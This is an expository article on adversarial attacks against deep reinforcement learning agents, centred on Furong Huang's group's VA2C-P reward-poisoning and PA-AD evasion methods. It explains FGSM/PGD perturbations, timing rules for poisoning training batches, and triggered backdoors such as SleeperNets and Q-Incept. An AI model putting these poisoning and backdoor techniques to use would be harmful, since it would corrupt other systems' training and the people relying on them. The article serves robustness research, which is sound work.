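# Furong Huang's work on adversarial attacks against deep reinforcement learning agents

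## Attacks on learned policies before Huang's papers (2017–2020)

Furong Huang is a computer scientist at the University of Maryland whose research includes how reinforcement learning fails under attack. In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent learns by trial and error to collect reward; in deep reinforcement learning, a neural network makes the agent's decisions. With her doctoral student Yanchao Sun, Huang wrote two papers on ways to make such agents fail. *Vulnerability-Aware Poisoning Mechanism for Online RL with Unknown Dynamics* (Sun, Huo and Huang, 2020) introduced VA2C-P, a method that corrupts the data from which an agent is still learning. *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?* (Sun, Zheng and colleagues, 2021) introduced PA-AD, which searches for the small changes to a trained agent's input that would harm its performance most. Da Huo of Shanghai Jiao Tong University worked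 on the first paper, and Ruijie Zheng of Maryland and Yongyuan Liang of Sun Yat-sen University worked on the second. Both papers became chapters of Sun's dissertation, *Towards Robust and Adaptable Real-World Reinforcement Learning* (2023), which Huang directed. Their funders included the US National Science Foundation and Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception, a programme of the defence research agency DARPA.

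Huang is an associate professor, and her faculty page, University of Maryland's *Furong Huang*, also lists affiliations in robotics and electrical engineering. In an interview, University of Maryland's *Furong Huang Builds AI Systems Designed to Act Reliably*, she said her goal is trustworthy agents whose actions people can anticipate. A 2022 profile, Innovators Under 35's *Furong Huang*, reports that she would rather design networks with robustness guaranteed before training starts than patch weaknesses as they turn up. According to the ethics statement in the PA-AD paper, attack research can serve her goal because a strong attack that needs full access to the agent is more useful to the agent's owner, who has that access, than to an intruder.

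### An agent and its return

The standard model of a task is the Markov decision process (MDP). It has a set of states, a set of actions, a probability $P(s'|s,a)$ of arriving in state $s'$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$, a reward $R(s,a)$, and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The agent's policy $\pi(a|s)$, here a neural network, maps what the agent observes to an action or to probabilities of actions. The return is the total reward the agent collects in an episode, such as one game.

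Two quantities measure how good a situation is. The value of a state is the discounted return the agent can expect from there on:

$$V^{\pi}(s)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}R(s_t,a_t)\;\Big|\;s_0=s\Big].$$

The Q-value $Q^{\pi}(s,a)$ is the same expectation, except that the agent first takes action $a$, regardless of its policy, and follows the policy afterwards. A low Q-value means the agent can expect little reward after taking $a$ in state $s$.

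Value-based methods such as the deep Q-network (DQN) estimate a Q-value for every available action, and the agent takes the action with the highest. Policy-gradient methods, such as advantage actor-critic (A2C) and proximal policy optimisation (PPO), adjust the policy directly. The network outputs a probability distribution over actions, the agent samples an action from it, and training makes actions that led to high reward more likely. A2C and PPO also train a second network, the critic, to estimate $V(s)$ as a baseline for judging actions, but the agent doesn't use it after training. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, note that value-based methods work best when the agent chooses from a set of discrete actions, while policy-based methods also suit continuous actions.

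The usual test tasks cover both cases. In Atari video games, the agent typically sees the last four frames in grey at 84 by 84 pixels, or 28,224 numbers, and picks one of a handful of joystick moves. In Pong, the return ranges from −21, when the agent loses every point, to +21. MuJoCo is a physics simulator in which the agent drives the joints of a simulated body. The agent's inputs there are much smaller, with 11 numbers for the one-legged Hopper and 111 for the four-legged Ant.

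### Small changes to the input

An adversarial perturbation is a change to a network's input that a person would hardly notice but that badly alters the output. A limit, $\epsilon$, restricts how much the attacker can change the input. Under the most common rule, no single number in the input may change by more than $\epsilon$, so the permitted inputs fill a small box around the true state $s$, called the $\epsilon$-ball, $B_\epsilon(s)$.

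A linear function shows why so little can do so much. If the output is a weighted sum of the inputs, the attacker adds $\epsilon$ wherever the weight is positive and subtracts it wherever the weight is negative. The output then rises by $\epsilon$ times the sum of the absolute weights. Each contribution is tiny, but an Atari input has 28,224 of them. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), Ian Goodfellow, Jonathon Shlens and Christian Szegedy argued that neural networks are close enough to linear for the same trick to work, with the gradient standing in for the weights. Their fast gradient sign method (FGSM) adds

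$$\eta=\epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(\theta,x,y)\big)$$

to the input $x$, where $\theta$ stands for the network's weights, $y$ for the reference output and $J$ for a loss that the attacker wants to raise. One image classifier got 89.4% of the altered images wrong, with an average confidence of 97.6%.

Networks are not really linear, so one long step can miss. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes several short steps of size $\alpha$, recomputes the gradient after each, and pulls the result back into the ball if it has left:

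$$x^{t+1}=\Pi_{B_\epsilon(x)}\big(x^{t}+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_{x^t} J(\theta,x^{t},y))\big).$$

Aleksander Madry and colleagues, in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017), ran projected gradient descent (PGD) from 100,000 random starting points around an image and argued that a network trained to withstand PGD would withstand a wide range of other attacks. PGD is still the standard benchmark attack, according to *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025). The attacker has to choose the loss that PGD maximizes. That choice is obvious for a classifier, where any wrong label counts as a success, but not for an agent.

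In an evasion attack, the attacker alters what a trained policy observes but leaves the policy and the real state unchanged. A poisoning attack instead alters the data the agent learns from, and the damage stays in the weights after the attack ends. Either attack can be white-box, where the attacker knows the victim's network, or black-box, where the attacker does not. As Sun and colleagues point out in the poisoning paper, one altered observation can send an agent into a state from which it does not recover, whereas one altered image causes at most one error in a classifier.

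### Evasion attacks, one step at a time

Sandy Huang (not Furong Huang), Papernot and colleagues published the first evasion attack on learned policies in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies* (2017). They applied FGSM to agents trained with DQN and two policy-gradient methods, TRPO and A3C (a close relative of A2C), on four Atari games: Chopper Command, Pong, Seaquest and Space Invaders. They assumed that a well-trained agent's highest-ranked action is the right one, and chose a loss that grows as the probability of that action falls. DQN selects a single action with certainty, so the gradient of this loss is zero almost everywhere. To get a usable gradient, they converted the Q-values into artificial probabilities.

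In many cases $\epsilon=0.001$ cut the return by half or more. Neighbouring shades in an 8-bit image are about 0.004 apart, so a change of 0.001 is lost when the image is stored in that format. An attacker would have to alter the network's input after the image had been converted, so the result is strong evidence about the network but weaker evidence of a practical threat. DQN agents tended to be more vulnerable than the others. When Sandy Huang and colleagues instead let the attacker make large changes to a few pixels, the best perturbation in one Pong frame added a fake ball below the real one.

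They also tested black-box attacks, in which the attacker trained its own agent on the same game, computed perturbations against that agent, and used them on the victim. These perturbations did less damage than white-box ones, and even less when the attacker and victim had used different training algorithms, but they still lowered the return substantially in most games.

Other groups soon varied when to attack. In *Delving into adversarial attacks on deep policies* (2017), Jernej Kos and Dawn Song examined how tiny changes to the input flip a policy's action. They injected noise only when the victim's value estimate was high, and so when it had reward to lose. Also in 2017, Yen-Chen Lin and colleagues used a model that predicts future frames to lure the agent toward a particular state. That attack did account for future steps, but the attacker picked the target state beforehand.

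Pattanaik, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Attacks*, objected to Sandy Huang's loss because making the best action less likely does not make the worst one more likely. Suppose an attack changes the probabilities of three actions from 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 to 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1. It has succeeded by that measure, but it does almost no harm if the second action is nearly as good as the first. Pattanaik and colleagues instead minimised $-\log\pi(a_w|s)$, where $a_w$ is the action with the lowest Q-value. Their procedure computes the gradient and tries several step lengths along it. It checks which action the agent would take for each resulting observation, then keeps the observation whose action has the lowest Q-value in the true state. On two small control tasks, balancing a pole on a cart and driving an underpowered car up a hill, this did more damage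 than Sandy Huang's method. Random noise also did more damage than Sandy Huang's method, provided the attacker drew many samples and used the Q-values to pick the worst. Much of the gain therefore seems to have come from knowing which actions are bad, and less from the gradient.

Pattanaik and colleagues called their attack optimal and proved that its loss maximises the probability of the worst action. They defined "worst" by the Q-value, which is the expected return if the agent acts normally from the next step on, but under a sustained attack the agent will not do so. An action with a tolerable Q-value may lead to a region where the policy is especially easy to mislead, and an attacker who ranks actions by ordinary Q-values will overlook that action. Sun and colleagues later called such attacks "myopic".

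### What the worst attack would be

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, put the problem on a formal footing with the state-adversarial MDP. The attacker replaces the state $s$ with some $\hat s$ from a permitted set $B(s)$. The agent acts on $\hat s$, while the environment moves on from the real $s$. For a fixed policy, the value under the worst possible attacker satisfies

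$$\tilde V(s)=\min_{\hat s\in B(s)}\sum_a \pi(a|\hat s)\sum_{s'}P(s'|s,a)\big[R(s,a,s')+\gamma \tilde V(s')\big].$$

The equation differs from Pattanaik's attack in its last term, where $\tilde V(s')$ is the value of the next state with the attack still running. With the ordinary value $V(s')$ there instead, the equation would describe an attacker who acts only once. Zhang and colleagues proved that applying the right-hand side repeatedly converges to the worst-case value, so the worst attack on a fixed policy is well defined. They also built a three-state example in which the policy that is best without an attack earns nothing under attack, while random behaviour earns something. For the defender, they showed that a policy that does best in every state against its own worst attacker may not exist.

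Solving the equation requires the transition probabilities, which an attacker rarely has, and a minimisation over the whole $\epsilon$-ball at every state. Zhang and colleagues offered two approximations for continuous control. They had found that attacks using the victim's own critic are only as good as that critic, and that PPO's critic estimates the wrong quantity. It estimates the value of the fake state, but the attacker needs the value of taking the resulting action in the real state. Their robust Sarsa attack therefore learns new Q-values from observing the fixed policy, with a penalty that keeps the estimates from changing sharply when the action changes slightly. Their maximal action difference attack uses no value estimates and pushes the agent's action probabilities as far as possible from what they would have been without the attack.

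That second attack came from a theorem that bounds the loss of value by a constant times the largest shift in action probabilities the attacker can cause. The bound is loose because, with $\gamma=0.99$, the constant is about 19,800 times the largest reward, while two values can never differ by more than 200 times that reward. The theorem therefore guarantees something only if the attacker can shift the probabilities by no more than about one percentage point. It was more useful for defence, as a reason to penalise such shifts during training.

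The experiments show how far an agent's apparent robustness depends on who attacks it. These are average returns over 50 episodes for agents trained with ordinary PPO, as Zhang and colleagues measured them:

| Task and limit | No attack | Random noise | Victim's critic | Maximal action difference | Robust Sarsa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, ε = 0.075 | 3,168 | 2,915 | 1,799 | 1,505 | 779 |
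| Walker2d, ε = 0.05 | 4,620 | 4,480 | 4,589 | 4,469 | 914 |
| Humanoid, ε = 0.075 | 5,271 | 5,648 | 5,495 | 1,140 | 1,036 |

The fourth attack cut the Walker2d agent's return by 80%. The first three cut it by about 3% at most, so the agent would have seemed robust if tested only with those. In the Atari game Pong, a ten-step PGD attack with $\epsilon=1/255$, which changes each pixel by at most one shade of grey, took a DQN agent's score from +21 to −21. An agent trained with half its frames under attack also fell to −21, but one trained with the new penalty still scored +21.

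These results don't rule out an attack that gets below robust Sarsa's 914. In *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (2021), Zhang and three of the same co-authors acknowledged that the earlier paper had given no explicit algorithm for solving its model. They proposed SA-RL, which trains a second agent to produce the altered observations.

### Poisoning before 2020

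There was less work on poisoning. In *Vulnerability of Deep Reinforcement Learning to Policy Induction Attacks* (2017), Vahid Behzadan and Arslan Munir attacked a DQN agent during training. They used FGSM to alter each new state so that the network would favour an action the attacker chose, and they didn't need to know the victim's weights or the MDP. The method treats an action much as an image attack treats a label, ignoring that each action affects which states the agent visits later and so what it learns from. It also suits DQN better than policy-gradient agents. A DQN chooses the target action once that action's value is slightly higher than the others, whereas a policy-gradient agent that gives the target action a probability of 0.51 still does something else 49% of the time.

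Most other work offered guarantees that depended on assumptions about what the attacker knows and controls. Sun and colleagues review several such attacks in the poisoning paper. Yuzhe Ma and colleagues (2019) poisoned agents that learn from a fixed batch of data, all of which the attacker can see before training begins. Amin Rakhsha and colleagues (2020) dealt with agents that gather data as they learn, but their attacker knows the MDP perfectly and can change the environment. Yunhan Huang and Quanyan Zhu (2019), and Xuezhou Zhang and colleagues (2020), falsified rewards for agents that learn Q-values, again assuming the attacker knows the MDP. Knowing the MDP is plausible when the whole task fits in a table of states and actions. But nobody knows the transition probabilities for a walking robot or a recommender system, which is usually why people use reinforcement learning for these tasks.

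Sun and colleagues found no practical method in this literature for poisoning a deep policy-gradient learner such as PPO or A2C. There were many evasion attacks, but when an agent withstood all of them, nobody could tell whether the agent was robust or the attacks were weak.

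## Poisoning an agent while it learns (2020–2021)

VA2C-P, Sun and colleagues' method, attacks an agent that gathers its own training data. In each of $K$ iterations, the agent uses its current policy to collect a batch of states, actions and rewards, then updates the policy from that batch. It collects the next batch with the updated policy. The attacker intercepts each batch before the update and may alter it.

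Poisoning a learning agent is harder than poisoning an image classifier. A classifier's training images usually all exist before training starts, so an attacker can plan every change in advance. The agent's future batches don't exist yet, and their contents depend on the policy that the current update produces.

Actions also have delayed consequences. Sun and colleagues give the example of an agent in state $s_1$ that can choose $a_0$ or $a_1$. Action $a_1$ gives a smaller immediate reward, so an attacker that considers only immediate rewards will lure the agent into choosing it. But $a_1$ eventually leads to a state, $s_{10}$, with a much higher reward, so the attack ends up helping the agent. An attacker that could simulate the task would foresee this, but simulation requires the transition probabilities. The attacker in this paper doesn't know them and can't try out actions in the task,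 so it learns only by watching the victim.

### The attacker's problem

The attacker may corrupt the states, the actions or the rewards in a batch. In a recommender system, for instance, an attacker could raise a teenager's recorded age (the state), slip a fake item into the list of recommendations (the action), or block a user's click (the reward). If $\mathcal{O}_j$ is the batch from iteration $j$, $f$ is the victim's learning algorithm, and a check mark denotes anything corrupted, the attacker at iteration $k$ wants to solve

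$$\min\sum_{j=k}^{K}L(\check\pi_{j+1})\quad\text{subject to}\quad\check\pi_{j+1}=f(\check\pi_j,\check{\mathcal{O}}_j),\quad U(\mathcal{O}_j,\check{\mathcal{O}}_j)\le\epsilon,$$

while corrupting at most $C$ of the $K$ batches. The loss $L$ is the victim's return if the attacker wants to do damage, or the distance to a chosen policy if the attacker wants to instil one. Doing damage is usually harder, because the attacker must first find out what bad behaviour looks like in an unfamiliar task.

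$U$ measures the size of the corruption. For rewards, it is the root-mean-square change over the batch, so $\epsilon$ is a looser limit here than in an evasion attack that limits every number separately. With 100 rewards and $\epsilon=0.1$, the attacker could change one reward by 1 if it left the other 99 unchanged.

The attacker can't solve this problem directly, because future batches are unknown and choosing the best $C$ of $K$ iterations is itself a hard combinatorial problem. VA2C-P therefore splits the attack into two decisions, when to attack and how.

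### When to attack

Some updates are easier to derail than others. Sun and colleagues measure this with the stability radius, the smallest corruption that shifts the updated policy by more than $\delta$ in at least one state:

$$\phi_\delta(f,\pi,\mathcal{O})=\inf\big\{\epsilon:\exists\,\check{\mathcal{O}},\;U(\mathcal{O},\check{\mathcal{O}})\le\epsilon,\;\max_s d\big[\pi'(\cdot|s)\,\|\,\check\pi'(\cdot|s)\big]>\delta\big\}.$$

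Here $\pi'$ is the policy after a clean update, $\check\pi'$ is the policy after a corrupted one, and $d$ is a distance between their action probabilities. An update with a small radius is vulnerable to poisoning.

VA2C-P fixes $\epsilon$ and estimates how far a corruption of that size can move the policy, rather than computing this radius. At each iteration it looks for a damaging corruption within the limit, simulates the update with and without it, and records the discrepancy between the two resulting policies. It averages the discrepancy over the states in the batch, whereas the definition takes the maximum over all states.

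The attacker then compares the new discrepancy with all the earlier ones. If it has already used $c$ attacks by iteration $k$, it attacks when the discrepancy reaches the quantile

$$1-\frac{C-c}{K-k}.$$

Suppose training lasts 1,000 iterations and the attacker may corrupt 300 of them. If it has corrupted 200 by iteration 500, it has 100 attacks left for the remaining 500 iterations. The threshold is then $1-100/500=0.8$, so the attacker attacks only if the current update ranks in the top fifth for vulnerability. If it had used 250 attacks by then, the threshold would be 0.9.

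The rule can rank an update only against past ones. If every update were more vulnerable than the one before, each would rank first when it arrived, and the attacker would use all 300 attacks on the first 300 iterations, the least vulnerable of the run.

The reason to look for large discrepancies is a bound on the damage that small ones can do. Proposition 2 in the paper states that if a corruption is smaller than the $\delta$-stability radius, the expected return falls by at most

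$$\frac{4\delta^2\gamma\max_{s,a}|A(s,a)|}{(1-\gamma)^2}+2\delta\sum_s g(s)\max_a|A(s,a)|.$$

The advantage $A(s,a)=Q(s,a)-V(s)$ measures how much better an action is than the policy's usual choice, and $g(s)$ is the discounted number of visits to a state. Both refer to the clean updated policy. With $\gamma=0.99$, $\delta=0.01$ and advantages of at most 1, the first term is 3.96 and the second is 2, which add up to about 6. Under this bound, a shift of one percentage point in the action probabilities could therefore reduce the return by six times as much as the worst single action. With $\delta=0.1$, the bound grows to 416.

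A more direct calculation gives a tighter limit. The discounted visits add up to $1/(1-\gamma)=100$, and each visit can add at most $2\delta=0.02$ to the loss, so the loss cannot exceed 2. But even a tight bound would only guarantee that a small discrepancy does little harm. A large one may also do little harm if the two policies differ only in states where the choice of action hardly matters. The timing rule is therefore a heuristic, and the evidence for it has to come from experiments.

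### How to attack

Once the future batches are out of the picture, the attacker's aim is to make the very next policy as bad as possible. It can't run that policy to see how it performs, so it has to estimate the return from data that the current policy gathered. The victim's own critic is a poor guide because it learns from corrupted batches. The attacker sees each batch before corrupting it, and so it can train a critic of its own, $\tilde V$, on the true data. It then minimises

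$$\mathbb{E}_{s,a\sim\pi_k}\left[\frac{\check\pi(a|s)}{\pi_k(a|s)}\big(G(s,a)-\tilde V(s)\big)\right],$$

where $G$ is the discounted reward that actually followed the action. The fraction corrects for the fact that the data came from the old policy $\pi_k$. If an action turned out better than the critic expected, the bracket is positive, and the attacker gains by making that action less likely. If it turned out worse, the attacker gains by making it more likely. Because $G$ includes later rewards, this estimate can recognise a lure like $a_1$, provided the victim has already followed that path to the end.

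The attacker uses projected gradient descent to find the corruption, which requires working out how each reward in the batch affects the next policy. There is a formula for this with the simplest learning algorithm, but not with PPO. For PPO, the attacker changes one reward slightly, simulates the victim's whole update, records the change in the estimated return, and repeats this for every reward in the batch. With a batch of 1,000 rewards, each gradient step takes 1,000 simulated updates.

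These simulations require a copy of the victim's policy. A white-box attacker copies the weights, while a black-box attacker trains an imitation on the same batches the victim receives, including any corrupted ones, and hopes that attacks that work on the imitation also work on the victim.

### The 2021 experiments

Sun and colleagues attacked four policy-gradient learners: vanilla policy gradient (the simplest of the family), A2C, ACKTR (a more elaborate relative of A2C) and PPO. The tasks were CartPole (balancing a pole), LunarLander (landing a spacecraft) and three simulated walking robots, Hopper, Walker and HalfCheetah. The policy networks were small, with two layers of 64 units, and training lasted about 1,000 updates. All results are averaged over ten random seeds and reported mostly as curves.

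The experiments had no earlier method to compare with VA2C-P, so they compared it with no poisoning, with random changes to the rewards in randomly chosen iterations, and with a version of VA2C-P that chose its iterations at random. The randomly timed version lowered the return more than random changes did, which suggests that the attacker's critic helps. Full VA2C-P lowered it further in almost every case, which suggests that the timing rule helps too.

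Random poisoning had little effect in many cases and sometimes helped the victim learn. Sun and colleagues attribute this to the same uncertainty that makes the lure backfire. Beating random poisoning is therefore weak evidence of an attack's strength, and the comparison with the randomly timed version is more informative.

The black-box attacker also lowered the return, but by less than the white-box attacker. An attacker with access to states, actions and rewards did better by checking all three at each iteration and corrupting the most vulnerable one.

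For targeted poisoning, the attacker tried to teach agents in CartPole and LunarLander to always move right. VA2C-P succeeded whether it corrupted states, actions or rewards. For comparison, Sun and colleagues tested Behzadan and Munir's FGSM method, strengthened with access to the victim's weights. The FGSM method failed in most cases, even with a much larger perturbation limit, because these agents sample their actions and don't always take the most likely one. VA2C-P avoids this problem by reducing the distance between the whole updated policy and the target policy.

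A final experiment tested VA2C-P on soft actor-critic (SAC), an off-policy algorithm, which learns from stored experience as well as fresh data. The attack reduced the return considerably, but the attacker could corrupt the rewards in every sample the victim drew from the store, with $\epsilon=0.6$.

### How far the claims hold

VA2C-P is a greedy attack. It worsens the next policy without accounting for how that policy will affect later batches. Sun and colleagues show that the greedy attack always stays within the attacker's limits but may not be optimal. It is optimal only if the change to this iteration's rewards that most lowers the next policy's return also lowers the returns of the policies after it. An attacker can check this condition for past iterations, but by then it is too late to change the attack on them. The critic handles the delayed effects of actions within an episode,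 but how to account for the effect of one update on the next remains unsolved.

The "black-box" attacker also doesn't have the victim's weights, but it must know which learning algorithm the victim uses in order to train its imitation and simulate an update. Xu, Zeng and Singh (2022), in *Efficient Reward Poisoning Attacks on Online Deep Reinforcement Learning*, list this as one of four limitations. The other three, they say, are that VA2C-P works only on on-policy learners, needs more computation than the victim, and must see a whole batch before changing any of it, which rules out victims that process each step as it happens. The SAC experiment partly addresses the on-policy limitation, but it requires a very well-placed attacker. Sun and colleagues acknowledge the heavy computation.

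Xu and colleagues proposed a much simpler attack. The attacker picks a policy at random and subtracts a fixed amount from the reward whenever the victim does roughly what that policy would do, so the victim learns to avoid those actions. In a maze, those actions are likely to include the only correct turn at some crossroads, in which case the victim never finds the exit. The attacker needs no model of the victim and rarely has to change the reward once the victim avoids the penalised actions.

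Xu and colleagues compared the two attacks in Sun's code, with a PPO agent learning to swim in simulation for 600 episodes. Without an attack, the agent's average return over training was 30.07. Black-box VA2C-P reduced it to 25.49, and the simpler attack reduced it to 14.75. Computing the attack took 7,049.5 seconds for VA2C-P and 135.7 seconds for the simpler attack. The limit on reward changes was an average of 1 per step, while an excellent swimmer earns about 0.12 per step by Xu and colleagues' figures, so VA2C-P achieved its 15% reduction with a very generous limit. The comparison covers one task and one learner, chosen by the simpler attack's inventors, and PPO learned less well in Sun's code than in theirs. Still, the result suggests that careful simulation of the victim may add little when the attacker can change rewards so freely.

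### Later poisoning attacks (2022–2026)

The simple attack also worked on off-policy learners. On the Hopper task, Xu and colleagues corrupted 1% of the training steps of an agent using the TD3 algorithm. Its best policy scored 159, compared with 3,502 without an attack. The attack changed each corrupted reward by 25, while a good Hopper agent earns about 4 per step.

In *Black-Box Targeted Reward Poisoning Attack Against Online Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Xu and Singh (2023) extended the idea to making the victim learn a policy chosen by the attacker. Their attacker subtracts from the reward a penalty proportional to the distance between the victim's action and the target action, so the changes to the rewards shrink as the victim learns the target policy. The attacker needs no knowledge of the learning algorithm. Xu and Singh also criticised the targets in the VA2C-P experiments as naive.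 An attacker may not have to falsify rewards at all. Wu and colleagues describe work by Sarkar and colleagues in which randomly delaying or dropping rewards left DQN agents playing Atari games at close to random level.

When an attack lowers return, whoever trains the agent can see it failing to learn. A backdoor attack avoids this because the agent behaves normally until a trigger, such as a small pattern in the image, appears in its input, and then takes an action the attacker has chosen. Rathbun, Amato and Oprea (2024) built *SleeperNets*, a backdoor attack that, like VA2C-P, edits the victim's data after the victim has finished gathering it and before the update. They first proved that the usual method, a fixed bonus for the target action and a fixed penalty for any other, can fail when another action leads to enough reward later on, which is the same problem as with the lure. To avoid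 this, SleeperNets uses the finished episode to estimate the value of what follows the action and subtracts that value from the reward, so that only the bonus or penalty counts.

In six tasks, including driving, trading and Atari games, agents poisoned this way took the target action 100% of the time when the trigger was present. Without the trigger, their return was at least 96.5% of an unpoisoned agent's. In a highway-merging task, a version of the older attack TrojDRL succeeded only 57.2% of the time. However, the altered rewards in SleeperNets can become very large, so a defender who looks for outliers might notice them. Q-Incept, from *Adversarial Inception Backdoor Attacks against Reinforcement Learning* (2024), keeps every altered reward within the range of the genuine ones. It still reached 100% success in Frogger and Pacman after poisoning 0.3% of the time steps.

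*When Backdoors Meet Partial Observability* (2026) also addresses when to attack. It describes an attack that plants printable triggers in the states where the agent's decision matters most, whereas VA2C-P ranks whole updates by how far the policy moves. The paper reports that its attack beat earlier backdoors on a real TurtleBot3 robot. According to *Plan2Cleanse* (2026), Vyas and colleagues showed in 2025 how to insert a backdoor without touching the training data, by editing the weights of a trained network.

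Some tasks are hard to poison whatever learning algorithm the victim uses. In *When Can You Poison Rewards?*, Aguilar Escamilla, Hong and colleagues (2026) found an exact test for this in tasks whose rewards and transition probabilities are linear in a set of features. The test is whether false rewards exist that make the target action better than every alternative by some positive margin, in every state the target policy visits, while leaving the reward for the target action unchanged. If they exist, the attacker needs to tamper with rewards only when the victim departs from the target policy, and the amount of tampering per episode shrinks towards zero. If they don't, no attack can reliably instil that policy with so little tampering, even in a learner with no defences.

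They tried the test on linear models of HalfCheetah, MountainCar and Pendulum that a neural network had learned. When the test predicted success, 97–100% of attacks succeeded, and when it predicted failure, 88–95% failed. Different training runs on the same task produced both vulnerable and resistant models, so the result applies to the learned model and not necessarily to the original task. The result also concerns an attacker who wants the agent to learn a particular policy. An attacker who only wants a low return, as in most of the VA2C-P experiments, can aim for any bad policy that the task allows.

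## The search for the worst possible change to what an agent sees (2021–2022)

An attacker who does the most damage at each step can still miss the most damaging plan. A task with two decisions shows how. The numbers are illustrative, but they satisfy the conditions of Lemma 25 in the PA-AD paper by Sun and colleagues. In state $s_1$, action $a_1$ leads to state $s_2$, while $a_2$ ends the episode with a reward of 5. In $s_2$, $a_1$ gives a reward of 10 and $a_2$ gives a reward of −10. The victim picks $a_1$ with probability 0.5 in $s_1$ and 0.8 in $s_2$. By altering what the victim observes, the attacker can shift the first probability by up to 0.4 and the second by up to 0.3.

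Without an attack, $s_2$ is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 10 = 6, so $a_1$ is the better action in $s_1$ as well. An attacker who suppresses the best action in each state makes $s_2$ worth nothing, but also keeps the victim out of $s_2$ nine times in ten, and the victim then collects the safe 5 instead. The victim does far worse if the attacker first steers it into $s_2$.

| Attack | Probability of $a_1$ in $s_1$ | Probability of $a_1$ in $s_2$ | Expected return |
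|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.8 | 5.5 |
| Suppress the best action in each state | 0.1 | 0.5 | 4.5 |
| Steer into $s_2$, then suppress | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

An attacker who ranks actions by ordinary Q-values makes the same mistake, because $a_2$ has the lower Q-value in $s_1$. An attacker who changes the action probabilities as much as possible has no reason to prefer 0.9 to 0.1, since both are equally far from 0.5.

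Sun and colleagues sorted the earlier step-by-step attacks into four types and proved that each can miss the worst case. Knowing which action is worst isn't enough to find it. Suppose three actions give rewards of 10, 5 and 0, and the attacker can raise the third action's probability by 0.2. Taking that probability from the first action lowers the victim's expected reward by 2, while taking it from the second lowers it by only 1, but an attacker who considers only the third action's probability would rate both changes the same. The proofs use tasks constructed for the purpose, so they don't show how often the attacks miss the worst case in practice.

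### Training an attacker

SA-RL, the method from *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*, finds such plans by training the attacker as a second reinforcement learning agent. The attacker observes the true state, its action is the altered observation, and it receives reward $-r$ whenever the victim receives $r$. The victim is part of the attacker's environment. If the victim's policy stays fixed, the best policy in this new MDP is a worst possible attack on the victim. In the example, the attacker would learn by trial and error that helping the victim reach $s_2$ increases its own reward one step later.

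The attacker's network outputs a change to the observation, and the program clips the result to keep it inside the $\epsilon$-ball. The attacker only has to run the victim and watch the rewards; it doesn't need access to the victim's weights. SA-RL made some simulated robots walk backwards, whereas robust Sarsa, the strongest earlier attack, had only brought them to a near standstill.

The SA-RL paper also includes an attack on an agent with no neural network. The agent crosses a small grid towards a target while avoiding traps, and it has exactly computed the best action for every cell. The attacker can only misreport the agent's position by one cell, but it can repeatedly make the agent walk into a trap. Some of the fragility of learned policies therefore comes from the policy itself, and a smoother or larger network would not remove it.

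A drawback of SA-RL is that the attacker's action can be very large. The attacker must output 11 numbers in Hopper but 28,224 in an Atari game with the input format from *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013), even though the victim has at most 18 actions to choose from. An untrained attacker also starts by adding what is effectively random noise, which barely affects most victims, so it learns little about which changes work. Alessio Russo and Alexandre Proutiere (2021) reduced the image to a few features before training their attacker, but somebody who knows the game has to choose those features.

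### From altered observations to altered policies

PA-AD starts from the fact that the victim's observation matters only through the action it leads to. If the attacker replaces each state $s$ with $h(s)$, the victim behaves exactly as if it saw the true state but followed a different policy:

$$\pi_h(\cdot|s)=\pi(\cdot|h(s)).$$

The attacker can therefore search among altered policies. Not every policy is available, because $h(s)$ must stay within the $\epsilon$-ball around $s$. The reachable policies are

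$$\mathcal{B}^H(\pi)=\{\pi_h:\;h(s)\in B_\epsilon(s)\text{ for every state }s\}.$$

With three actions, the possible action probabilities in a state form a triangle, with one corner for each action. The victim's own probabilities are a point in the triangle, and those the attacker can reach form a patch that contains this point. The patch is larger when $\epsilon$ is larger or when the network's output changes sharply with its input. In each state, the attacker chooses a point from that state's patch, and its choice in one state doesn't restrict its choice in another.

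PA-AD separates two problems that SA-RL handles together. The first is working out how an altered observation changes the victim's action probabilities. This depends only on the victim's network, so an attacker who has the weights can calculate it. The second is working out how those changes affect the return, which depends on the environment. The attacker doesn't know the environment and has to learn about it by trial and error. PA-AD uses reinforcement learning only for this second problem.

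### How far to push

Sun and colleagues proved that the attacker doesn't need to map the whole patch in every state, which would be impractical. Their Theorem 4 shows that at least one worst policy is always on the outermost boundary of the reachable set, so the attacker can search only there. A policy is on this boundary if, in every state, the attacker has pushed the action probabilities as far as they will go in some direction away from the victim's own.

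The proof relies on a result by Dadashi, Ali Taïga and colleagues (2019), in *The Value Function Polytope in Reinforcement Learning*, about policies that differ in only one state. Suppose an agent has two ways of acting in state $s$ and uses the first with probability $\mu$. Let $c_1$ be the discounted reward it expects to collect before it next returns to $s$ if it acts the first way, and let $d_1$ be the average discount that applies on its return. Let $c_0$ and $d_0$ be the same quantities for the second way. Then

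$$V(s)=\frac{\mu c_1+(1-\mu)c_0}{1-\mu d_1-(1-\mu)d_0}.$$

A ratio of two straight-line functions either rises throughout, falls throughout or stays constant. The values of the other states move in the same direction, because the change can affect them only through later visits to $s$. In an example from Dadashi and colleagues, an agent can wait for no reward or leave with a reward of 1. The value keeps rising as the probability of leaving increases, though not in a straight line. With $\gamma=0.9$, leaving with probability 0.5 at each step is worth 0.91, and leaving at once is worth 1.

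Suppose that in some state $s$, the attacker could push a worst reachable policy further in the same direction. Compare three policies that are identical outside $s$. In $s$, the first keeps the victim's own probabilities, the second is the worst policy with its partial push, and the third is pushed as far as the attacker can reach in that direction. The attacker can reach the first by leaving $s$ alone, so its return can't be below that of the worst policy. The return therefore falls or stays level over the first part of the push. Because the return can't reverse direction along the push, it doesn't rise over the rest, and the full push does at least as much damage. Repeating this for every state gives a worst policy on the boundary.

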